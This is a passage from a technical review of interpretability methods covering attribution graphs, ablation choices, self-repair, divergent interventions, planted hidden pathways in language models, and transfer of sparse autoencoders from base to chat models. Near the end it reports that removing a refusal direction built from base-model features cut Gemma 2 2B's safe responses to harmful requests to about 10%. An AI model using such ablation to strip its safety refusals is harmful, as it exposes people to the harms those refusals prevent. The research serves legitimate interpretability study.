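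The strictest test compared the whole local replacement model with the network. Ameisen and colleagues made the same edit to both and compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. One layer after the edit, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of 0.4, so the predicted changes were probably about the right size.

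The errors then compounded over several layers, so that the predicted change gradually became less accurate in direction and could become wildly wrong in size. The largest transcoders reconstruct ordinary activations best, but they were worse at predicting the size of the change and showed signs of being slightly worse at predicting its direction. As with the epidemic surrogates, a better fit to ordinary data did not lead to better predictions of interventions.

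Sets of transcoders trained separately for each layer predicted the direction of an edit's effects about as well as the cross-layer transcoder, and errors accumulated slightly faster in the largest sets. A cross-layer transcoder can skip steps in the network's computation, but on this test that did not make it worse overall at predicting the effects of edits.

### What the frozen parts leave out

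Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the predicted effect sizes are wrong because the local replacement model freezes normalisation. The real network repeatedly divides the activation by a measure of its length, so a large edit also shrinks the rest of the activation. For example, the activation (5, 12) has length 13. The table shows how much its first coordinate changes, after division by the length, when something is added to that coordinate.

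| Amount added | True change | Predicted change, length frozen at 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| 11 | 0.415 | 0.846 |

The prediction is 23% too high for the small edit and about twice the true value for the large one. It also misses the effect on the second coordinate, which the large edit lowers from 0.92 to 0.60. The local model matches the network exactly if there is no edit, so it must lose some accuracy as the edit grows unless the network is linear.

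The graphs also can't predict how an edit changes attention, because they treat attention as fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The model probably attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph can't show this. Editing the features for "Aunt" might move attention elsewhere, which the graph would not predict. The tests would not detect this error, because they hold attention fixed in the network as well. Their scores therefore overstate how well the graphs would predict edits to a network that runs normally.

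The error nodes have no incoming arrows, so an edit can't change them in the local model, though the computation they stand for may well change in the network. For a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led the model to refuse.

The graph also leaves out inactive features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Ablating the features for a familiar name might therefore activate the "can't answer" features, but a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan doesn't normally include them. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

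### A replication on a known mechanism

The interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a task that other researchers had already explained. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues found neurons in the model that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder that recovered part of this mechanism. One of the most influential features for one likely answer promotes year endings above 12, and especially above 60. But it does so almost regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790.

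Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and another only when it was 1711. A third promoted small numbers, which is usually wrong for this task. Goodfire selected all of them using a single prompt, and notes that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

The replication included no edits. Goodfire calculated how much each feature adds directly to the score for each year, which leaves out effects that pass through other features. The replication is therefore evidence about whether the surrogate finds familiar parts, but not about whether it predicts the effects of ablation. Steering against the "1711" feature on prompts with other starting years would test whether the feature's narrowness reflects the network or only the transcoder.

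A joint report from several laboratories, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, includes a replication in which researchers found and edited features in Llama-3.2 1B that track where clauses end. The edits changed how the model continued "Because the suspect changed the file", which can be followed by "he was arrested" or "was discarded". Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts, since a graph for 57 + 39 doesn't directly show how the model adds other numbers.

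### One circuit under two ablations

The prediction from a circuit is simpler, that the behaviour will survive ablation of the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the result of this test depends heavily on the ablation method.

Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position in a sequence, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One connection tells an attention head only where each token is in the sequence. Suppose that a proposed circuit leaves this connection out:

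- If the ablation uses values from another sequence, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every sequence. The circuit scores perfectly.
- If the ablation uses zeros, the head loses the positions and the circuit fails. For "y, x, z, x, w", the right outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. A head that averaged over the whole sequence instead would output 0.4 every time.

Three automated search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit for this task, but all three recovered it perfectly when Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation that the searches used.

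The choice of replacement activations also matters in trained models. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything outside it with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it never gave the right answer, although random guessing would be right a third of the time. It did much better when they used average activations instead. The activations from the other prompt contain evidence for the wrong sport, while the averages mostly don't favour any sport. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate where recall happens, so its failure doesn't refute their claim.

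In the original study, the circuit that completes sentences with "Mary" or "John" recovered 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. Ablating individual connections instead of whole attention heads raised the median well above 100%. The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. If the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 89%, but the average of the ratios is 138%. An average near 100% can also hide large errors in both directions on individual prompts.

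Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. When ablated components are set to zero, the circuit must also work out that a name should come next, whereas replacing them with their averages over similar sentences supplies this information. Both tests are reasonable, but a high score on one is only weak evidence of a high score on the other. Someone who plans to zero out components should therefore test the circuit that way too.

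### What the benchmark has added

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues removes some of this freedom. It fixes the alternative prompt for every test prompt and tests each search method at many circuit sizes. Its main measure of mismatch is

average of |1 − f| over circuit sizes

where f is the circuit score and 0 is best. The table gives results on the "Mary" and "John" task for one fast search method, with different ablations during the search. Every final test used values from the paired prompt.

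| Ablation during the search | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Values from the paired prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Averages | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned constants | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| None (random circuits) | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The first row has an advantage because its search and test use the same ablation. In GPT-2, changing the ablation raised the score by at least 0.26, while switching to an exact search method lowered it by only 0.01. The exact method scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen. It measures each connection's effect separately, which may not predict what happens when many connections change together. However, Mueller and colleagues also gave it fewer examples because it is slower.

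The benchmark also tests whether features can stand in for the variables of a simple algorithm. In one task, researchers patch the part of Gemma 2 2B that supposedly represents a city's country, and check whether only answers about the country change. At the best layer, directions learned for this purpose scored 67%, ordinary coordinates 65% and SAE features 56%. SAE features generally did no better than ordinary coordinates on the other tasks either, so readable labels didn't make interventions more predictable here.

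Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe later entries to the benchmark. Averaging the scores of several search methods helped, as did resampling the prompts and dropping connections whose estimated effect changed sign. The resampling entry, which also made two other changes to how it selected connections, scored 0.01 on the "Mary" and "John" task in Qwen. It did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 for the best earlier method, perhaps because that task has only 110 training prompts. Other entrants improved the alignment of variables by using non-linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues showed that such flexible maps can score well even on networks with random weights.

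### Self-repair

When a component is ablated, later components often partly compensate for it, as in the "hydra effect" mentioned earlier. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this after ablating single attention layers of language models. It happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

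They also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token, which can look like repair. Suppose that earlier layers give a token a logit of 10, 4 of which comes from one attention layer, and that a late MLP then reduces the total by a quarter. Ablating the attention layer lowers the final logit from 7.5 to 4.5. The drop is 3 instead of 4, even though no other layer has taken over the attention layer's function.

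*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads by comparing the change in a head's direct contribution to the logit with the change in the final logit. If a head directly adds 2 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair across several model sizes and families, but the repair was imperfect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them. One possible cause is the final normalisation. Removing a head's output often shortens the activation, and dividing by this smaller length enlarges what is left.

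*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how large such changes can be in the GPT-2 circuit for "Mary" and "John". This circuit contains "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and eight "backup" heads that seemed to take over when the name movers were ablated. The paper retested these heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The table shows how much three heads contribute to the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names, measured by ablating each one. Head 10.2 is head 2 in layer 10.

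| Head | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (backup) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 (backup) | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 (normally favours the wrong name) | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Two of these heads went from harming the task to helping it. A surrogate that gave each head a fixed effect would get even the direction of their effects wrong. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers barely changed, by 0.02 at most. They seem to contribute all the time, so "backup" may be a misleading name for them. The original study used average activations and measured only direct effects, which could explain some of the disagreement.

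### Redundant causes

Testing components one at a time can miss a cause because of self-repair, or because two components do the same job at the same time. In the earlier two-node network, either node is enough to make the output 1, so ablating only A or only B doesn't change the output. Someone who tested the nodes one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but ablating both changes the output from 1 to 0.

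An alternative is to start with both nodes off and restore one. This detects redundant causes but misses components that only work together:

| Rule for the output | Effect of removing one node | Effect of restoring one node | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if either node is 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 only if both nodes are 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The interaction is the first effect minus the second. In GPT-2, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that restoring name mover head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29. The head ranked first among all 144 by restoration and twelfth by removal. Nine heads that help the network notice a repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine were in the top 26 by removal, but only one was in the top 26 by restoration.

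The effects of ablating single heads don't add up to the effect of ablating a group. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowers the difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by about 1.08 once the circuit is gone, because those heads then push the output towards the wrong name. A circuit score measured with the circuit intact would not show this reversal.

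Testing every group of heads is impractical. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, and larger models have far more. Researchers can instead test groups of heads that seem to share a function, but they first need some idea of what the heads do.

Compiled models with known circuits are much easier test cases. In 99 of the 129 such models that Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined, interactions were practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. Methods that test components one at a time will therefore tend to look more reliable on these models than they are on ordinary language models.

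### How steering depends on strength and input

Steering requires choosing how strongly to change a feature. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG", and its graph includes a feature for producing an A in the second position. Multiplying this feature by −1 had only a minor effect on the output, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues often needed negative factors where ablation should have been enough. When they added a feature that was not active on a prompt, they often had to make it much stronger than it normally gets.

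They suspect that their edits capture only part of each mechanism, and the graph may still be right about that mechanism. But raising the strength of an edit until the expected effect appears is a weak test, because many directions will change the output if the edit is strong enough. Fixing the strength in advance and predicting the size of the effect would be more informative.

The same edit can also have different effects on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Ablating a feature labelled "say 'during'" would therefore do nothing on some of these prompts.

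Interactions make this worse as the edit gets stronger. Suppose that a feature has strength m, the rest of the network supplies a value b that depends on the prompt, and the logit of some word is m + 0.5·m·b. Steering then changes the logit by the following amounts:

| Added to m | Prompt with b = 0 | Prompt with b = 2 | Prompt with b = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 4 | +4 | +8 | −4 |

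If a researcher measured the effect only on prompts with b = 0, their prediction for the second kind of prompt would be off by 1 after a small edit and by 4 after a large one. For the third kind, they would also get the direction of the effect wrong.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved a general limit for patching:

|interaction| ≤ (size of the change in the component) × (size of the change in everything that bypasses it) × (maximum curvature)

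The curvature measures how far the rest of the network is from being linear, so a linear network has no interactions. The researchers moved the activation of each of six GPT-2 heads from its value on one prompt towards its value on another, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change.

How well removal and restoration agree therefore depends heavily on how similar the two prompts are. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the "Mary" and "John" task, the correlation was 0.92 when the other prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 Medium, it was only 0.15. Patching results from two nearly identical prompts are easier to interpret, but they are poor evidence about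 larger edits. Even the largest changes in these experiments only moved a head to a value it takes on a real prompt, and a steering factor of −5 can go well beyond that.

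## When an intervention gives the right answer by the wrong route

An intervention can push an activation outside the range that real inputs produce. The later layers may then arrive at the expected answer through a mechanism that real inputs never trigger. A surrogate that predicted this answer would pass the intervention test without describing the network's normal mechanism.

### How an edit leaves the natural range

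Copying ordinary values from one input to another is enough to cause this, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove with a simple case. Suppose that a network's activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take the rightmost point, c + (r, 0), and the top point, c + (0, r). Patching the first coordinate of the rightmost point into the top point gives c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

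√(r² + r²) = r√2

so it lies 41% further out than the edge of the disc. Both of its coordinates occur in natural activations, but never together.

Patching coordinates is guaranteed to keep activations inside a set only if the set contains every combination of its coordinate values. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. For any other convex shape, the proof shows that some patches land outside it, but not how many. If activations are spread evenly over a disc and researchers patch between random pairs, about 9% of the results fall outside the disc.

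Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested mean-difference patching (which adds the difference between two classes' average activations), SAE reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS). Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one sample must move to match another. For all three methods, edited activations were further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. So even the ΔCE test, which only replaces an activation with its reconstruction, puts the network in a somewhat unnatural state. Grant and colleagues stress that this divergence doesn't by itself invalidate the methods.

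### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence has no effect on the output. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v from the null space of W changes nothing that follows, because Wv = 0 and so W(h + v) = Wh. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing that coordinate from 3 to 1 may create a new combination of values but leaves the output the same.

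Divergence is "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour after the edit. Grant and colleagues give an example with a four-number activation h and three hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if the units sum to more than zero. Class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B activations.

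| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of the two A activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit changes the answer to "A" for both B activations. For the first, it works entirely through u₃, which no natural activation switches on. For the second, it works through u₁, as the first A activation does. Whether an edit works by a route that natural activations use can therefore depend on the input.

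Grant and colleagues propose moving an edited activation to the nearest point between natural A activations and checking whether the effect remains. In this example, the nearest point for both edited activations is the midpoint, where the sum is zero. The effect disappears even for the edit that used only u₁, so the check can also reject an edit that works by a familiar route.

An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After the edit to the first B activation, the network outputs "C" when this number exceeds 0.75, whereas without the edit the threshold is 1.25. Tests that use only numbers below 0.75 would miss the change.

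Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. Someone who only wants to control the output may not care which route an edit takes, but the route matters for a claim about how the network normally produces that output.

### A penalty for unnatural edits

To keep edits closer to natural activations, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS:

loss = DAS loss + ε · (½‖ĥ − h\*‖² − ½ · cosine similarity of ĥ and h\*)

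Here ĥ is the edited activation, and h\* is the average of natural activations whose variables have the values the edit should produce. For example, if the edit should turn a singular subject into a plural one and keep the past tense, h\* averages activations from past-tense sentences with plural subjects. The constant ε sets the weight of the penalty.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions found by this training also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes, but the runs used different training losses, so divergence may not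 have caused all of that variation. Grant and colleagues note that the penalty reduces divergence in general and doesn't target the pernicious kind.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had already argued about a specific kind of hidden pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output:

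h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first coordinate is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries x.

Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 5, the same as if the patch had replaced x, but h₃ is still 1. The difference between the inputs in the disconnected coordinate, h₁, caused the patch to activate the dormant one, h₂.

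Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the "Mary" and "John" task. They used DAS to find a direction that represents which name comes first. They searched once in the neurons of an MLP layer that seems to contribute little to this task, and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is what the patch is meant to achieve.

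| Part patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected from its output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without the component that the main name-copying heads can't read. It was also close to the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names.

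Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They found one with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also found such directions for factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. They showed that patching along a direction there is closely related to a method for editing facts by changing a model's weights, so successfully editing a fact is weak evidence that the edited layer stored it.

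Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Natural activations also vary in disconnected dimensions, so a direction that captures this variation will usually have a disconnected part, which they regard as a fact about the geometry of activations.

They also apply the test to h₃, the coordinate that carries x in the toy network. Without its disconnected part, patching along h₃ has only 20% of its usual effect, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The figure for the supposedly illusory direction is 40%, so the test wrongly ranks that direction above h₃. But the toy network is a poor place for this test because its output is a single number. All directions that affect the output have connected parts along the same line, and if researchers rescale these parts to length 1 before patching, both directions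 have their full effect. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the two directions artificial in this network, since rotating the coordinates can make them swap roles.

Their disagreement about GPT-2 is more substantial. The MLP patch switched the model's answer to the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half when a probability drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 47% reduction lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. That is a large effect for one layer, even if it rarely changes the answer.

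Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction may only represent "return the other prompt's answer" and may not work for any other facts. The GPT-2 Small experiment doesn't have this problem because it tested on new names and sentence templates.

Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment and got similar accuracies, about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. The two groups therefore mostly agree about what the patches do, but they disagree about whether an effect that combines disconnected and dormant directions reveals structure in the network. The −8% for the whole MLP activation is good evidence that the effect does not reveal the network's normal mechanism, although opposing contributions within the layer could also produce this result.

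### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the toy network, the difference between the two activations has three perpendicular parts, some with opposing effects on the output. Patching along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and patching h₃ raises it by 4. Patching everything raises it by 4, the sum of the three effects.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of perpendicular parts add up in this way whenever the rest of the network is approximately linear. A learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remainder of the activation has an opposing effect. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, the MLP direction contributed 47% and the whole activation −8%, which implies that the remainder contributed roughly −55%.

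DAS training favours these directions because its usual loss keeps falling as the counterfactual answer becomes more likely, even past the effect that the network would naturally produce. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on one learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across 14 models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess in this last state by training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input.

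Unusually large effects are therefore poor evidence that DAS has isolated a concept. They don't prove that it found a hidden pathway either, since ordinary parts of a network can also oppose each other. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation, but other evidence supports it.

### Planting silent pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created test cases with a known route by adding hidden pathways to four trained models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

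Each planted unit reads the input x of a later MLP layer and computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is silent on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. For example, if u·x never exceeds 4 on these prompts and b is 4.3, an edit that raises it to 5.3 gives the unit a strength of 1. They usually set the unit's effect so that exceeding b by one natural standard deviation moves the logit difference by about 3.

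They planted 24 units at a time. Half had directions in which natural activations vary a lot, and half had directions in which they barely vary. Some units favoured the answer that an edit was likely to aim for, while others pushed the output in random directions. There were four families of pathway:

- "Silent" pathways add new units that write to the output.
- "Hijack" pathways send the extra signal through one existing neuron.
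- "Distributed" pathways spread it over 64 existing neurons.
- "In-range" pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each within its normal range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. These included copying whole activations, mean-difference patching at various strengths, and several forms of DAS. After each edit, they switched off the planted pathways and checked the answer again. If the edit had produced the intended answer and switching off the pathways flipped it, they counted the edit as a success by the wrong mechanism.

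### Distance and the clamping test

On the "he" or "she" task, wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, so a large distance from the nearest natural activation was not a good warning sign. Liu and Chen evaluated such measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and distance to the nearest natural activation gave only 0.21 to 0.46. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while a genuine change often requires a larger edit.

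Distance also can't separate harmless from pernicious divergence. In a small artificial network, a distance threshold that caught 90% of the pernicious cases flagged at least 93% of the harmless null-space changes too.

Their alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at the layers after the edit. They first record the normal range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the edited run, force every neuron back into its range, and calculate

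contribution = (logit difference lost by clamping) / (typical logit difference on natural prompts)

If clamping reduces the logit difference from 5 to 1 and the typical logit difference is 4, the contribution is 1. Harmless divergence in a null space scores zero because it doesn't change any later neuron.

The table gives the range of AUROC values across the four models and two tasks. For the last column, Liu and Chen moved the later activations towards combinations seen on similar natural prompts, then clamped them.

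| Pathway family | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping does well on the first three families, but Liu and Chen designed those families to push individual neurons outside their normal ranges, which is what the test detects. For silent pathways, clamping practically switches the planted units off, and so does the procedure that defines the correct label. Liu and Chen describe these results as a sanity check.

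The in-range family is a harder test. If two neurons normally take values between 0 and 1 but are never both high, a hidden pathway can set both to 1 and the clamp will leave them unchanged. Clamping alone scored at most 0.70 on this family in the three larger models. Adding the projection raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on "is" or "are" in Qwen, but not on "he" or "she" in Qwen, where the score was 0.48.

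The GPT-2 scores are less certain. Some are based on very few wrong-mechanism successes, as few as 14 for one family. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware reduced the number of these successes from 246 to 66 and the clamping score from 0.86 to 0.76.

### Searches that find the planted pathways

DAS often found the planted pathways when it was free to use them. On the "he" or "she" task, the first three families supplied more than half of the logit difference in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and family. On "is" or "are", this happened in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but in 47% to 76% in Qwen. An explanation can therefore have high interchange intervention accuracy and still be almost entirely wrong about the mechanism. Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem with alignment maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm, but here a single linear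 direction is enough to cause it.

Liu and Chen also ran a restricted search that could not use the 32 main directions of natural variation or the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. Even without most of the genuine signal, the search succeeded on 8% to 26% of "he" or "she" examples with the first three families. Most of these successes relied on planted pathways.

In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in the layers after the edit had different effects on the two searches. On the "he" or "she" task, it reduced the share of the unrestricted search's successes that relied mainly on the first three families from at least 98% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could usually reach the answer through the model's own mechanism. With the penalty, at least 92% of the restricted search's remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

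### Signs of hidden pathways in unmodified models

Planting hidden pathways shows whether a detector finds them and whether a search uses them. It can't show how often ordinary training produces such pathways, because Liu and Chen chose the number, position and strength of the ones they planted. So they also ran the clamping test on unmodified models and looked for successes with a contribution above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference.

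With whole-activation copying, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task exceeded this threshold. When the restricted search in Pythia-6.9B excluded only one main direction and the usual DAS direction, it succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes exceeded the threshold. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

These results are reassuring only about pathways that push individual neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three families, but at most 2.6% for the in-range family. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss pathways through attention or other positions.

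Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On "is" or "are", 49 of 154 restricted successes exceeded the threshold when the search excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 did when it excluded four. These cases make up about 30% of successes but only about 2% of attempts, because the search succeeded on only 6% of examples. On "he" or "she", the shares of successes were 14% and 12%, from about 70 successes each. All the cases came from edits at the final token in one layer. Copying the whole activation there produced no such cases, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808 successes.

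The suspicious edits used normally active neurons that had gone outside their usual range. These edits were also 2.5 to 7 times further from natural activations than copies of the whole activation at the same place. This pattern resembles the hijack and distributed pathways, but nobody can switch off a natural pathway to check whether the answer flips. Clamping may also trigger self-repair in later layers, which would distort the measured contribution. Liu and Chen therefore call these cases candidates.

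## Comparing surrogates before and after the weights change

Developers often change a network's weights after initial training. They turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations, and they may later prune the chat model by setting some weights to zero. Fitting a new surrogate after every change takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tested whether the old one still works.

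### From base models to chat models

In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues transferred SAEs between the base and chat versions of small language models. In Mistral-7B, replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions raised cross-entropy by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat model. These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of activations with unusually large norms, which the base SAE reconstructed very badly. Transfer failed completely in the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during fine-tuning. There, the base SAE raised cross-entropy by 6.99 and the chat SAE by 0.06.

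*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) repeated the test on six newer pairs of models with up to 9 billion parameters, and separated the effect of changing the weights from the effect of changing the text. Moving from web text to conversations raised the base SAEs' unexplained variance (FVU) by about 5% while the weights stayed the same. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%, so most of the increase came from the text.

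A surrogate with a small average loss can still have a larger error in an important direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares base SAEs for a Gemma chat model with versions trained further on conversations. The two gave similar cross-entropy, but their reconstructions of the direction that controls whether the model refuses a request were about 31 degrees off for the base SAE and 11 degrees off for the further-trained one. Transfer can also depend on depth. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), base SAEs transferred to the fine-tuned version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, at every layer tested except the deepest.

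### Old features in new places

Galichin and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to "feature drift", meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones. They ran both models on the same text and kept the 13–17% of tokens where the models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the overlap between the two sets of active features, calculated as for circuits, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each model had 100 active features per token, so the two shared between 18 and 67 of them.

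The selected tokens were the ones where the activations differed most, so some difference in features was inevitable. A case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is better evidence. Galichin and colleagues took the 64 base-SAE features whose activity in the chat model increased most on harmful requests and combined their directions to approximate the refusal direction. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, the same as removing the true refusal direction. When they chose the 64 features using the base model's activity instead, only five were the same, and removing the new combination left about 70% of responses safe.

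This shows that researchers can build a working refusal direction by combining directions from the old SAE. Galichin and colleagues fitted the combination to the true direction and tested it as a whole, so the result doesn't show that each feature kept its meaning.

### A series of pruned networks

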